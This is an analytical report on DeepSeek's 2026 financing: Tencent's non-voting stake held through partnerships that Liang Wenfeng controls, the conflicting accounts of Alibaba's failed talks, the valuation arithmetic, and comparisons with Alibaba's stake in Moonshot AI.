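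Without a special contract, Tencent's votes could have become decisive only if Liang had lost control of the partnership, which was a remote possibility. After a 20 percent issue, the partnership would have held 52.8 percent, Liang 27.2 percent and Tencent 20 percent. The partnership could have elected directors alone. With Tencent's support it would have had 72.8 percent, enough to amend the articles against Liang's wishes, but Tencent could instead have sided with Liang to block the amendment.

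### Was the increase a response to Tencent?

The timing suggests that the capital increase was connected to the talks. The registry recorded it on Monday 27 April, after Bloomberg's report of 23 April and DeepSeek's release of a preview of V4 on 24 April. Chen, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, relayed the Chinese edition of Fortune's reading that Liang was strengthening his control before letting investors in. On this account, the change was also meant to prepare for a stock market listing and to retain staff by giving their shares a market price. The increase itself cannot have set that price, because no outside investor took part.

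Four days would have been enough for Liang to react, because he controlled both existing shareholders and needed nobody else's agreement. But the talks had begun before the public reports appeared, so he presumably knew of Tencent's interest before Bloomberg did. The dates therefore fit equally well with a response to Tencent and with a step he had planned since DeepSeek first decided to sell shares.

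The numbers fit less well with a defence against Tencent. Liang already had all the votes, and a 20 percent shareholder could not have outvoted him with or without the increase. His direct holding would also have fallen below one third, ending the veto that DigiTimes described, once DeepSeek issued more than about 2 percent in new shares, unless he bought some of them. Even the original 3 percent plan would have done this. To keep that veto in his own name after Tencent took 20 percent, he would have needed at least 41.7 percent beforehand, since 41.7 × 0.80 is about 33.4.

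The increase left Liang with a larger claim on DeepSeek's value after any sale of shares. He would have kept 71.6 percent instead of 67.4 after a 20 percent issue, and 86.8 percent instead of 81.8 after a 3 percent issue. The increase was also much easier before outsiders invested. At a pre-money valuation of $20 billion, a new investor would have had to pay $10 billion for the third of the enlarged company that Liang's new capital represented. Investors who had just bought in at that valuation would hardly have accepted a large issue to the founder on easier terms.

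*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, an analysis by the newsletter CIW, links the April filing to the structure of the June round, in which Tencent's money went into a partnership without votes. The filing came first and left Liang firmly in charge, but he could have set up such a partnership without raising his direct holding. No source with knowledge of his reasons has explained the increase. He was more likely preparing for outside investors in general than for Tencent in particular, because the increase benefited him whether or not Tencent invested.

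## Alibaba's talks and the conflicting accounts of how they ended

Reporters gave a percentage for the stake Tencent proposed to buy, but they reported no price or stake size for Alibaba in 2026. Their sources disagree about whether Alibaba negotiated at all. The only specific offer attributed to Alibaba dates from 2025, and Alibaba denied it.

### The report of February 2025

On 7 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, reports spread online that Alibaba wanted to pay $1 billion for 10 percent of the company. TechNode's *Alibaba denies it has made 1 billion investment in DeepSeek* (2025) put the implied valuation at $10 billion, which must be post-money if the stake was exactly 10 percent. Yan Qiao, a vice president of Alibaba Group, replied on social media that the rumour was false, but that Alibaba applauded DeepSeek as a fellow Hangzhou company. Alibaba's American shares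 rose more than 6 percent in pre-market trading later that evening.

Yan's statement is the only on-the-record comment from either side about an Alibaba investment, so it deserves more weight than an anonymous rumour. But Yan denied only that Alibaba was investing, so the two companies may still have been in contact. The denial is consistent with Mint's March 2025 report that Alibaba executives had met Liang to discuss possible cooperation.

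The rumoured price implied a valuation far below the roughly 350 billion yuan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026. At the reported valuation, $1 billion would have bought just under 2 percent of DeepSeek. A 10 percent stake would have cost about 35 billion yuan, more than all the outside investors in the round paid combined.

### The accounts of April to June 2026

In April 2026, The Information and Bloomberg both reported that Alibaba was in the talks alongside Tencent, but neither reported what Alibaba was offering. This time, no Alibaba executive publicly denied it. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's shares fell in Hong Kong on the Thursday of Bloomberg's report.

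The first reports of trouble came in early May. Dong (2026), in *大厂永远理解不了梁文锋*, credited the Chinese outlet White Whale Lab (Baijing Laboratory) with the news that Alibaba's negotiations had reached a deadlock. The news broke just before The Information's 8 May report on the enlarged round. Within hours, early on 9 May, BlockBeats' *DeepSeek's Financing Negotiation with Alibaba Falls Through* (2026) reported that the talks had collapsed, a stronger claim because deadlocked talks can resume. It credited a monitoring service called Dongcha Beating and cited nobody with knowledge of the negotiations.

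Around the same date, market sources told Caixin that Alibaba had probably never taken part in the round. On 10 May, Sing Tao Headline's *DeepSeek傳首輪融資目標500億人幣* (2026) went further, reporting that Alibaba had never discussed the round with DeepSeek, but it attributed this only to sources cited by mainland media. The newspaper may have been paraphrasing Caixin, so the two claims could have the same origin. The same article also reported that both Tencent's and Alibaba's negotiations had run into difficulty, which contradicts the claim that Alibaba never discussed the round. United Daily News repeated the rumour that talks had broken down but treated Alibaba's investment as undecided, and noted that neither Alibaba nor Tencent had responded officially.

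On 3 June, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had taken part in early discussions but did not invest. Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Reuters, in a report relayed by Yicai Global (2026), named four investors that day: Tencent, the battery maker CATL, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com. The newsletter China AI Dispatch wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly turned Alibaba away, but did not say who had reported this.

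The final figures leave almost no room for an undisclosed Alibaba stake. In *DeepSeek融资510亿估值4000亿*, a columnist writing as Xieyang Yunpiao (2026) listed contributions that add up to 50.98 billion yuan, in a round of about 51 billion. Alibaba could in theory have invested through one of the listed funds, but Liang's team insisted on checking the true identity of the investors behind every fund, according to a person cited in TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026).

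The accounts therefore agree on the result and differ on what came before it:

| Date in 2026 | Account | Did Alibaba negotiate? | Who ended the talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 April | The Information, Bloomberg | Yes | Talks still under way |
| About 8 May | White Whale Lab, as relayed by Dong | Yes | Deadlock, no side blamed |
| 9 May | BlockBeats | Yes | DeepSeek refused close ties |
| About 9 May | Caixin's market sources | Probably not | Does not apply |
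| 10 May | Mainland media, as relayed by Sing Tao Headline | No | Does not apply |
| 3 June | Bloomberg | Yes, early on | Not stated |
| Early June | China AI Dispatch | Implied | DeepSeek |

### Which account the evidence favours

Bloomberg's June version is the most credible. It agrees with what two newsrooms had reported in April, and Bloomberg's reporters had followed the round throughout. In April, anyone on DeepSeek's side had a reason to exaggerate Alibaba's interest, because two rival bidders make a higher price easier to defend. But by 3 June investors were signing term sheets, which set out the main terms of a deal, and there was little to gain from inventing a bidder that had dropped out.

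The claim that Alibaba never took part rests on people described only as market sources, and the market for DeepSeek's shares was full of false information. *虚构的百亿份额*, an investigation by Zou and Liu (2026) for the magazine Caijing, found that investment firms rumoured to be DeepSeek's backers had raised money publicly without receiving an allocation of shares. Middlemen offered one investor existing DeepSeek shares that could not have been for sale, because the June investors had agreed not to sell for five years. A little-known company showed the same investor fake proof that it had 3 billion yuan. Somebody in this market could easily have passed on a confident story about Alibaba without contact with either company. The reports that the talks collapsed also lack a named or clearly described source, so they call for the same caution.

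Caixin's version could still be partly right if "taking part" means making an offer, since Alibaba could have held exploratory talks in April without making one. That would also explain why Bloomberg learned of a 20 percent proposal from Tencent but nothing comparable from Alibaba. An investor at a leading firm on the final list told Zou and Liu that nobody's place was guaranteed until the last moment, so a company could drop out without either side formally ending talks.

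Sing Tao Headline's firmer claim, that Alibaba never discussed the round, contradicts both The Information and Bloomberg. It could be true only if those outlets' sources mistook another negotiation, such as one over cloud computing, for talks about shares. People close to Alibaba might have preferred to say that it had never bid once rumours of a failed bid were spreading, but there is no evidence that the claim came from them.

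How far the talks went is less clear. The two sides could not have deadlocked over conditions without discussing them. If the reports of Alibaba's demands are accurate, the talks must have gone beyond a first meeting, which makes even the softer version of Caixin's claim hard to accept.

### The conditions Alibaba reportedly wanted

BlockBeats gave the fullest explanation of the breakdown. It wrote that Alibaba wanted the investment to strengthen its AI ecosystem, in which its Tongyi and Qianwen (Qwen) models would be built deeply into products such as the shopping site Taobao and the map service Amap. DeepSeek, according to BlockBeats, preferred the offers with the fewest contractual conditions.

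Alibaba can put its own models into its own shopping site without DeepSeek's agreement, so this account leaves unclear what DeepSeek would have had to do. Alibaba might have wanted DeepSeek to adapt its models for Taobao, share research with the Qwen team, or give Alibaba's apps new models first. Each would have affected DeepSeek's freedom differently. Adapting a model for one customer takes engineers' time, while early access for Alibaba could have delayed open release to everyone else.

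BlockBeats was also unreliable about the rest of the round. It suggested that a state fund might lead the investment on relatively relaxed terms, but according to TMTPost, the state fund that eventually invested put in only 1 billion yuan and was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. This gives little reason to think BlockBeats had good inside information about the negotiations, though it doesn't disprove the account of Alibaba's demands.

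The reported link to Alibaba's cloud business comes from Dong, who wrote that Alibaba had at some point planned to count computing from Alibaba Cloud toward the price of its stake. Suppose Alibaba bought a $1 billion stake under such a plan, paying $400 million in cash and supplying $600 million worth of computing. DeepSeek would get processing power without having to buy scarce chips, but it could spend 60 percent of the investment only with Alibaba, at prices Alibaba helped set. If the computing cost Alibaba $400 million to provide, the stake would cost it $800 million in total.

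Such a deal would have made DeepSeek more reliant on one supplier, and it had other ways to get computing power. It could rent from Alibaba, Tencent or a competitor as an ordinary customer, and by June it was recruiting staff for its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. Unlike cloud credit, cash could help build that centre. However, Dong gave no source or date for the proposed deal, so it may date from the 2025 contacts rather than the 2026 talks.

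Dong also wrote that Alibaba had asked for a substantial stake and had tried to secure a say in the board's strategic decisions. If true, this would be the most serious demand of all, because a director with a veto over strategy could have directly influenced DeepSeek's research and release policy, which a 20 percent stake alone does not allow. But Dong named no source for the claim, and neither The Information nor Bloomberg reported anything similar. In the same passage, Dong wrote that DeepSeek had flatly refused Tencent's 20 percent proposal, whereas Bloomberg's source had described only reluctance. The claim about the board may therefore be a guess at why the talks had stalled.

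### Why Tencent invested and Alibaba did not

The most common explanation is that Alibaba competes too directly with DeepSeek. Industry insiders told the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper, that Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were both very unlikely to invest. United Daily News reported that they compared the idea to BMW or Mercedes buying into Volkswagen, since each carmaker already has a complete system of its own. Alibaba has the Qwen models, a cloud business and a chip designer. It invested actively in other model developers in 2023 and early 2024, but turned towards its own research as Qwen improved and the group grew stricter about returns on its AI spending.

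Taken literally, this argument would also rule out Tencent, which sells cloud computing and trains its own models too. Alibaba had already invested in Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, even though all three compete with Qwen. If Alibaba had given up on buying into rivals by 2024, it is hard to see why it was in talks with one in April 2026.

The argument is stronger as a claim that Alibaba competes with DeepSeek more directly than Tencent does. Alibaba, like DeepSeek, built its reputation on open models that developers can download, so the two compete for the same users. In August 2026 Alibaba unveiled its largest model yet and DeepSeek unveiled a very cheap one, and both were trying to win over developers around the world, according to CNA's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026). Tencent depended less on the success of its own models and had offered DeepSeek's R1 in its Yuanbao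 app since early 2025.

Alibaba was also trying to get its own businesses to use Qwen. It had announced in 2023 that it would build the models into them, but its units chose their own technology, and some teams were so unimpressed with Qwen that they used Meta's Llama well into 2024, The Information reported. Some Alibaba apps later used DeepSeek's R1. Any deal that brought more DeepSeek technology into Alibaba's products would have made this problem worse for the Qwen team. Tencent had already accepted a similar conflict with its own model developers.

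The other common explanation concerns how Tencent treats the companies it backs. TMTPost suggested that Tencent got in partly because it tends to support them without intervening, and partly because its business and DeepSeek's already fitted together well. The second reason seems to conflict with BlockBeats' account, in which Alibaba's talks failed because it wanted to fit DeepSeek into its business. Both accounts could be true if Tencent was content with the access that R1's open licence already gave it, while Alibaba wanted obligations written into a contract. This is a guess, because no published source describes either company's draft terms.

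Tencent's reputation for patience probably mattered less than TMTPost implied, since Tencent reportedly first asked for up to a fifth of DeepSeek. The investment it finally made carried no voting rights, so Liang did not have to trust Tencent to stay out of shareholder decisions. Its reputation could still have reassured him about informal pressure, for example over which products DeepSeek should build first.

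DeepSeek accepted money from NetEase and JD.com, so it had no general objection to large internet companies. JD.com is one of Alibaba's main rivals in online shopping. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot competes with DeepSeek's, was among the investors. This fits the idea that the companies with the most to lose from DeepSeek's success were the least suitable investors, although ByteDance may never have asked to invest.

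Nobody has reported whether DeepSeek offered Alibaba the terms that Tencent accepted. If it did, Alibaba probably declined because it already had its own Qwen models and little use for a small stake without voting rights or commercial ties. Otherwise, Liang chose Tencent over Alibaba for unknown reasons. The first explanation requires fewer assumptions, since Tencent cut its request from 20 percent to about 3 percent before it got a deal, and there is no sign that Alibaba made a similar concession.

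## The stake Tencent accepted: money without votes

In June 2026 Tencent paid a reported 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) for slightly less than 3 percent of DeepSeek, with no voting rights. The round raised just over 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, at a valuation of roughly 350 billion. Tencent invested the same sum in a second round that autumn, also without voting rights, which raised its stake to about 4 percent.

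DeepSeek never announced the June round, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The reported terms therefore come from unnamed sources, chiefly two people with direct knowledge of the matter who spoke to The Information. The size of the stakes is better documented. The company registry showed the change of ownership in July, and several listed companies that had invested through funds disclosed what they had bought.

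### How the partnership separates money from votes

The Information reported that investors had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang instead of into DeepSeek itself. The registry later confirmed most of this arrangement. Tencent's investment worked as follows:

1. Two Tencent units, Shanghai Hengxiu and Shanghai Zhimian, became limited partners in Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership founded in mid-May. Together they hold more than 33 percent of it, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026).
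2. Hangzhou Chengli (the June partnership, from here on) bought new shares in DeepSeek's operating company and now appears in the registry as their owner. It held 8.52 percent of DeepSeek after the round.
3. The managing partner of the June partnership is a company called Hangzhou Chengce, as Zhidx's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) found in company records. Liang owns 99 percent of it.
4. When DeepSeek's shareholders vote, Liang's management company decides how to cast the partnership's 8.52 percent.

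Tencent would receive any DeepSeek dividends through the partnership. If DeepSeek had paid a dividend of 1 billion yuan after the June round, the partnership would have received 85.2 million yuan, and Tencent's third of that would have been about 28 million yuan before any fees. Tencent would have had no vote in a shareholder decision on whether to pay the dividend.

Liang's own 20 billion yuan does not seem to have passed through the June partnership, which holds the outside investors' money. STAR Market Daily listed the shares of those investors, who include the battery maker CATL, NetEase, JD.com and four investment firms, and the shares add up to almost exactly 100 percent.

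### What a limited partner may do

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships* (2006) sets the rules for such a vehicle. The general partners have unlimited liability for the partnership's debts, while a limited partner can lose only what it has agreed to contribute. In exchange, a limited partner may not manage the partnership or represent it to outsiders. Voting the partnership's DeepSeek shares is part of managing it, so Liang's company decides how to vote them.

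Tencent may do several things that the law does not count as management. It can make suggestions about how to run the partnership, help choose the auditor and obtain the audited accounts. It can read the account books where its own interests are involved. It can sue a partner who infringes its interests, and it can sue on the partnership's behalf if the manager neglects to use the partnership's rights.

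These rights apply to the partnership, which owns little except DeepSeek shares. Its accounts might show what the shares cost and an estimate of their current value, but not what DeepSeek pays for chips or researchers. A direct shareholder can ask to inspect DeepSeek's own records, but the direct shareholder here is the partnership. Liang's management company would have to make the request, and it has no reason to. Tencent could argue in court that failing to ask was neglect, but it would have to explain why a manager who already runs DeepSeek needs to inspect it.

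Replacing the manager would also be difficult. Unless the partners have agreed on other grounds, they can expel a partner only for failing to contribute money, for irregular practices, or for causing losses deliberately or through gross negligence, and all the other partners must agree. Tencent would need the support of CATL, NetEase, JD.com and every fund in the partnership. They would also have to find a new general partner, because a partnership with only limited partners must dissolve. The partnership agreement must set out its own conditions for removing a managing partner, which might make removal somewhat easier, but nobody has published DeepSeek's agreement.

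Under the partnership law, each partner has one vote unless the agreement provides otherwise. A partner that contributes a third of the money therefore does not automatically get a third of the votes, even on matters the partners decide among themselves.

The law does, however, allow limited partners to compete with the partnership, trade with it and pledge their share of it as security for a loan, unless the partnership agreement forbids this. A general partner may not compete with the partnership at all. Tencent did not give up the right to train its own models or sell cloud computing to DeepSeek's rivals by becoming a limited partner. Any such restriction would have to be in a contract.

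### The lock-up, information and later rounds

A limited partner can normally sell its share to an outsider after giving 30 days' notice, if the sale complies with the partnership agreement. DeepSeek's investors reportedly agreed not to sell for five years. Reuters attributed this term and the lack of votes to The Information but could not immediately verify either (*China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

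If the five years run from the closing of the round, Tencent cannot sell before June 2031. DeepSeek plans to go public in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Tencent could therefore be unable to sell its stake for more than four years after the listing. The reports do not specify whether a listing would shorten the lock-up.

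The lock-up affects control as well as returns. A shareholder who dislikes a company's strategy can usually vote against it or sell, and the threat of a large sale can pressure managers. Tencent gave up both options for five years. If Liang decided to spend the whole 50 billion yuan on research with no prospect of revenue, Tencent could object but would have to stay invested.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was the only outside investor to invest directly in DeepSeek, putting in about 980 million yuan. It kept its voting rights and did not have to accept the lock-up.

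In return, the other investors get "preferential financial information" and priority to invest in later rounds, according to TMTPost. The information would make up for some of what the partnership takes away, because the investors would otherwise have little right to see DeepSeek's figures. TMTPost did not say what the information includes, and it noted that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had officially confirmed the terms. Quarterly revenue would help Tencent value its stake. DeepSeek is less likely to have agreed to disclose the cost of each training run, because that would be much more useful to a competitor.

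Later reporting supports the right to priority. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (STAR Market Daily, 2026) cites a person close to the second round who said first-round investors could secure their allocations before others. The article also reports that second-round investors received little material about the company, which gives some reason to doubt that DeepSeek shares information generously. That may refer only to what they saw before they invested, in which case it does not contradict TMTPost.

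Liang also relaxed some of the terms he first wanted. According to Liu Jing, DeepSeek initially set a minimum of 5 billion yuan per investor, then lowered it to 1.5 billion because very few Chinese funds could put even 3 billion into one deal. Liu Jing also heard that DeepSeek preferred investors with no stake in another developer of large models. That condition would have excluded Tencent, which had backed MiniMax, along with nearly every leading fund, but DeepSeek did not enforce it.

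### The ban on recruiting DeepSeek's staff

Liang kept his demand that investors not hire DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to found companies. According to The Low Down, investors also had to promise not to let the other AI companies in their portfolios hire DeepSeek's employees.

Liang gave the reason at a four-hour online meeting with investors in mid-May. He told them that keeping the team stable was "more important than money and resources" and called the team's stability DeepSeek's biggest risk. According to Liu Jing, he also said DeepSeek was willing to help other companies, including developers of competing models, as long as they did not take his staff. He seems to have worried more about investors hiring DeepSeek's staff than about their learning from its work, which is consistent with DeepSeek's practice of publishing its models.

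The hiring ban restricts Tencent more than a pension fund or a battery maker, because Tencent employs AI researchers and would gain from hiring DeepSeek's. The promise about portfolio companies is harder to keep, because Tencent can instruct its own recruiters, but a minority shareholder in a company like MiniMax cannot normally decide whom that company hires. Tencent could perhaps promise not to help such companies recruit from DeepSeek.

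Xiaomi and, reportedly, ByteDance had recently hired well-known researchers away from DeepSeek, but neither company is a named investor in either round, so the hiring ban does not apply to them. The ban closes off Tencent as a future employer, which may weaken the remaining staff's bargaining position. Nobody has published the wording, so it is unclear how long the ban lasts, whether it covers an employee who applies to Tencent unprompted, or what the penalty for a breach would be.

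DeepSeek does not seem to object to such departures from other companies. In October it agreed to lead a funding round for Winverse AI, a robotics start-up whose founder, Hu Han, had been a chief scientist at Tencent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. There is no sign that DeepSeek encouraged Hu to leave, and no report that it made Tencent a similar promise about recruitment.

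### Tencent's share after the June round

Bloomberg reported a valuation of roughly 350 billion yuan without specifying whether this included the new money. Tencent's share depends on the answer:

If 350 billion is post-money: 10 / 350 = 2.9 percent

If the 50 billion comes on top: 10 / 400 = 2.5 percent

Both figures have support. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gave 350 billion as the post-money valuation. United Daily News' *DeepSeek獲510億元融資名單出爐* reported in June that the company database Qichacha listed a valuation of 400 billion for the round.

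Caixin relied on a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. The fund invested 2.9 billion yuan through the June partnership and received an indirect 0.8265 percent stake in DeepSeek, which valued DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. If Tencent paid the same price, its 10 billion yuan bought 2.85 percent.

Reuters warned that the filing does not show whether the fund bought new or existing shares, or whether all investors had the same rights, so the result might not be the official valuation of the round. Filings by two other listed companies imply slightly different valuations. Shanghai Securities News' *DeepSeek估值到底多少？三只A股公告数据“打架”* (2026) calculated values from 325 billion to 357 billion yuan from the three filings, all well below 400 billion. The highest value comes from a medical device maker that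 paid 750 million yuan for "approximately" 0.21 percent, and rounding explains the difference. If the true figure was 0.214 percent, the value would again be about 350 billion.

The registry figures lead to the same result, since a third of the June partnership's 8.52 percent is 2.84 percent. Outside investors, including the national fund, paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a total value of about 352 billion. That fits a valuation of 300 billion yuan before the investment, plus the 51 billion that Liang and the outsiders paid in. Tencent's reported offer in May, 6 billion yuan for about 2 percent, also implied 300 billion. Qichacha's figure of 400 billion probably counts the new money twice.

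After June, Tencent owned an interest of about 2.85 percent in DeepSeek, roughly a seventh of the 20 percent it had reportedly proposed in April. Someone else held the voting rights to that stake.

### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July, within weeks of closing the first round. It sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and ended with about 100 billion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Chinese media put the final sum at 105.5 billion yuan, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported nearly $16 billion, which is about the same amount.

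Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan to the second round, the same amount as in June, according to a 21st Century Business Herald report cited in Guo Wenqing's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). CATL doubled its contribution to match. Tencent needed to invest only about 3 billion yuan, or 2.85 percent of the new money, to keep its percentage from the first round. It invested more than three times that after several months of owning a stake without votes.

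The investors again put their money into a partnership, this time Hangzhou Chengyan, and again got no votes. Liang's management company runs this partnership too. Before the investors joined, the company accounted for 5,000 of the partnership's 6,000 yuan of registered contributions. Afterwards its share was 0.0001 percent, but it still decided how to vote all of the partnership's DeepSeek shares.

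Some investors asked through their fund managers for better terms but learned there was almost no room to negotiate, a person familiar with the matter told STAR Market Daily. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Demand was strong enough that DeepSeek could do without it. The reports on the second round do not mention whether the five-year lock-up also applies to the new money.

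### Why 9.57 percent of the partnership is about 1.65 percent of DeepSeek

The company records published in November list a Tencent unit, Shanghai Hengxiu, with 9.5653 percent of Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek through the partnership is therefore about 1.65 percent, not 9.57 percent. A direct 9.57 percent stake would have been worth nearly 60 billion yuan, about six times what Tencent paid in that round.

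Tencent also kept its interest from June, which shrank when DeepSeek issued more shares. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, according to IT Home. Adding the two interests together gives:

New interest = 9.5653% × 17.265% = 1.65 percent

June interest after dilution = 2.84% × 16.447 / 19.919 = 2.35 percent

Combined interest = about 4.0 percent

This estimate assumes that Tencent holds exactly a third of the June partnership, that the partnership neither bought nor sold DeepSeek shares in the second round, and that each partner's economic share matches its registered contribution. The last assumption would be wrong if Liang's management company took a cut of the profits, as fund managers usually do. The estimate would be too low if Tencent also had money in one of the investment funds among the other partners. Starting from 2.5 percent instead of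 2.84 percent would reduce the total to about 3.7 percent.

IT Home reported that DeepSeek registered another change of investors on 24 November, a week after the second round. It did not describe the change, so the ownership may have shifted slightly since.

The records do not confirm how much anyone paid. The partnership's registered contributions total only 3.44 billion yuan, a small fraction of the reported amount. But the percentages are consistent with the press reports. If 10 billion yuan was 9.5653 percent of the partnership's money, the partnership raised about 104.5 billion, close to the 105.5 billion reported for the whole round.

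The valuation is slightly less certain. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gave a post-money figure of 615.5 billion yuan, while World Journal gave 607.8 billion and noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. If the new shares, which made up 17.43 percent of DeepSeek's enlarged capital, cost 105.5 billion yuan, the company was worth about 605 billion afterwards. That matches the pre-money valuation of 500 billion reported by The Standard. Tencent's share hardly depends on which valuation is used, since 10 billion yuan is 1.65 percent of 605 billion and 1.62 percent of 615.5 billion.

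At the lower valuation, Tencent's combined interest was worth about 24 billion yuan on paper, compared with the 20 billion it had paid. All of the gain came from the June investment, which had risen by about 40 percent in five months.

### How much the missing votes matter

The table uses the registry figures to estimate who controls DeepSeek's votes after the two rounds. It assumes that Liang still casts the votes of Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership he shares with people connected to High-Flyer, and that the earlier owners neither bought nor sold.

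| Registered owner | After the June round | After the second round | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang directly | 31.0 percent | 25.6 percent | Liang |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 60.2 percent | 49.7 percent | Liang |
| June partnership | 8.5 percent | 7.0 percent | Liang's management company |
| Second-round partnership | None | 17.3 percent | Liang's management company |
| Direct outside investors | 0.3 percent | 0.4 percent | The investors themselves |

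Liang did not need the investors' votes to stay in charge. His own holding and Ningbo Cheng'en's came to 75.3 percent after the second round, more than the two thirds required for major changes. If every investor in the two partnerships had held shares directly and voted against him, they would have had about 24 percent, including 4 percent for Tencent, and could not have blocked anything.

In the short term, Tencent lost more by not being a shareholder of record than by giving up its votes, because it has no legal right of its own to inspect DeepSeek's books.

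The partnerships' votes will matter more as DeepSeek sells more shares. If Liang had only the 75.3 percent, he would lose his two-thirds majority once new voting shares made up more than about 11 percent of the company. The partnerships' votes give him control of nearly all of the total, so new voting shares could reach about 33 percent before he lost that majority. A stock market listing could easily push new shares past 11 percent. But Bloomberg's sources expect DeepSeek to restructure before it lists, and no one has reported whether the partnerships will survive it in their present form.

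## Two comparisons: Alibaba in Moonshot AI and Microsoft in OpenAI

In the year to March 2024, Alibaba bought about 36 percent of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot. Microsoft held 32.5 percent of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, before recent funding rounds diluted its stake to about 27 percent. Both stakes were well above the 20 percent of DeepSeek that Tencent reportedly proposed to buy. The clearest limits on both developers came from their need for computing power and from their contracts, and there is little public evidence that Alibaba or Microsoft used shareholder votes to direct them.

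### Alibaba's purchase of 36 percent of Moonshot

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* states that the group invested a total of about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for preferred stock representing about 36 percent of its equity. Holders of preferred stock usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closes down. The report's entry for Moonshot does not mention votes, vetoes or board seats, so the size of the stake is much clearer than how much control Alibaba got with it.

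Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024 that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. Just under half of Alibaba's $800 million investment was in cloud computing credits rather than cash. The Financial Times attributed this to two people familiar with the deal, in an article that Futu News republished as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba declined to comment.

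Microsoft and Amazon transfer cash to start-ups that agree to spend it on their servers. According to one of the newspaper's sources, Alibaba never transferred the money for computing to the start-ups it backed, but held it in an escrow account, which reserves funds for an agreed purpose, and could count it as incoming revenue. Moonshot could therefore spend nearly half of Alibaba's investment only with Alibaba.

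The reported valuation of $2.5 billion does not quite match the stake, since paying $800 million for 36 percent implies a value of about $2.2 billion. The annual report gives a total for the whole year, so Alibaba may have bought some of its shares earlier at a lower price.

Moonshot had good reasons to accept computing as payment. American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China, and one Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing was worth more than cash because so few companies had a cluster of 10,000 processors. Start-ups also had fewer places to raise money after relations with the United States worsened and Chinese venture capital shrank. A person with knowledge of the deals said this weakened the start-ups' position in negotiating cloud prices. Alibaba supplied 80 percent of the money in Moonshot's February round.

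One of Dong's unsourced claims is that Alibaba had planned to count computing toward the price of a stake in DeepSeek. The Moonshot deal also makes this claim more believable, because Alibaba had done something similar there, but it does not confirm it.

### Moonshot's later investors, models and suppliers

Alibaba's large stake did not stop Moonshot from taking money from Alibaba's competitors. In May 2024, Tencent was already in talks to invest, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba emerges as major backer of high-flying Chinese start-up Moonshot AI* (2024). Tencent and Alibaba later took part in a $500 million round that was led by the investment firm IDG and valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. In May 2026, the venture arm of Meituan, a rival of Alibaba in food delivery, led a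 round of about $2 billion. An investment firm of the state-owned operator China Mobile also took part, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation* (2026).

Moonshot also changed its release policy while Alibaba was a shareholder. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* reports that the company originally kept Kimi's model closed but began to publish its models after DeepSeek's success with open releases. Moonshot released K2 openly in July 2025 and published the weights of its much larger K3 in July 2026. These models compete with Alibaba's open Qwen models for the same developers. If Alibaba had wanted to use its stake to protect Qwen, this was an obvious time to do so.

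Alibaba may nonetheless have had a veto over new investors or open releases and chosen not to use it. Moonshot's growth was making Alibaba a great deal of money. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars, reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion in July at a $35 billion valuation.

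Alibaba's current percentage stake is not public, but the reported rounds allow a rough estimate. The calculation below treats each valuation as post-money and assumes Alibaba bought no further shares. The early 2026 figures come from Verdict.

| Round | New money | Valuation | Alibaba's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 investment | About $0.8 billion from Alibaba | See above | 36 percent |
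| Around the end of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 31.8 percent |
| Early 2026 | $0.7 billion | $10 billion | 29.6 percent |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 26.6 percent |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 24.0 percent |

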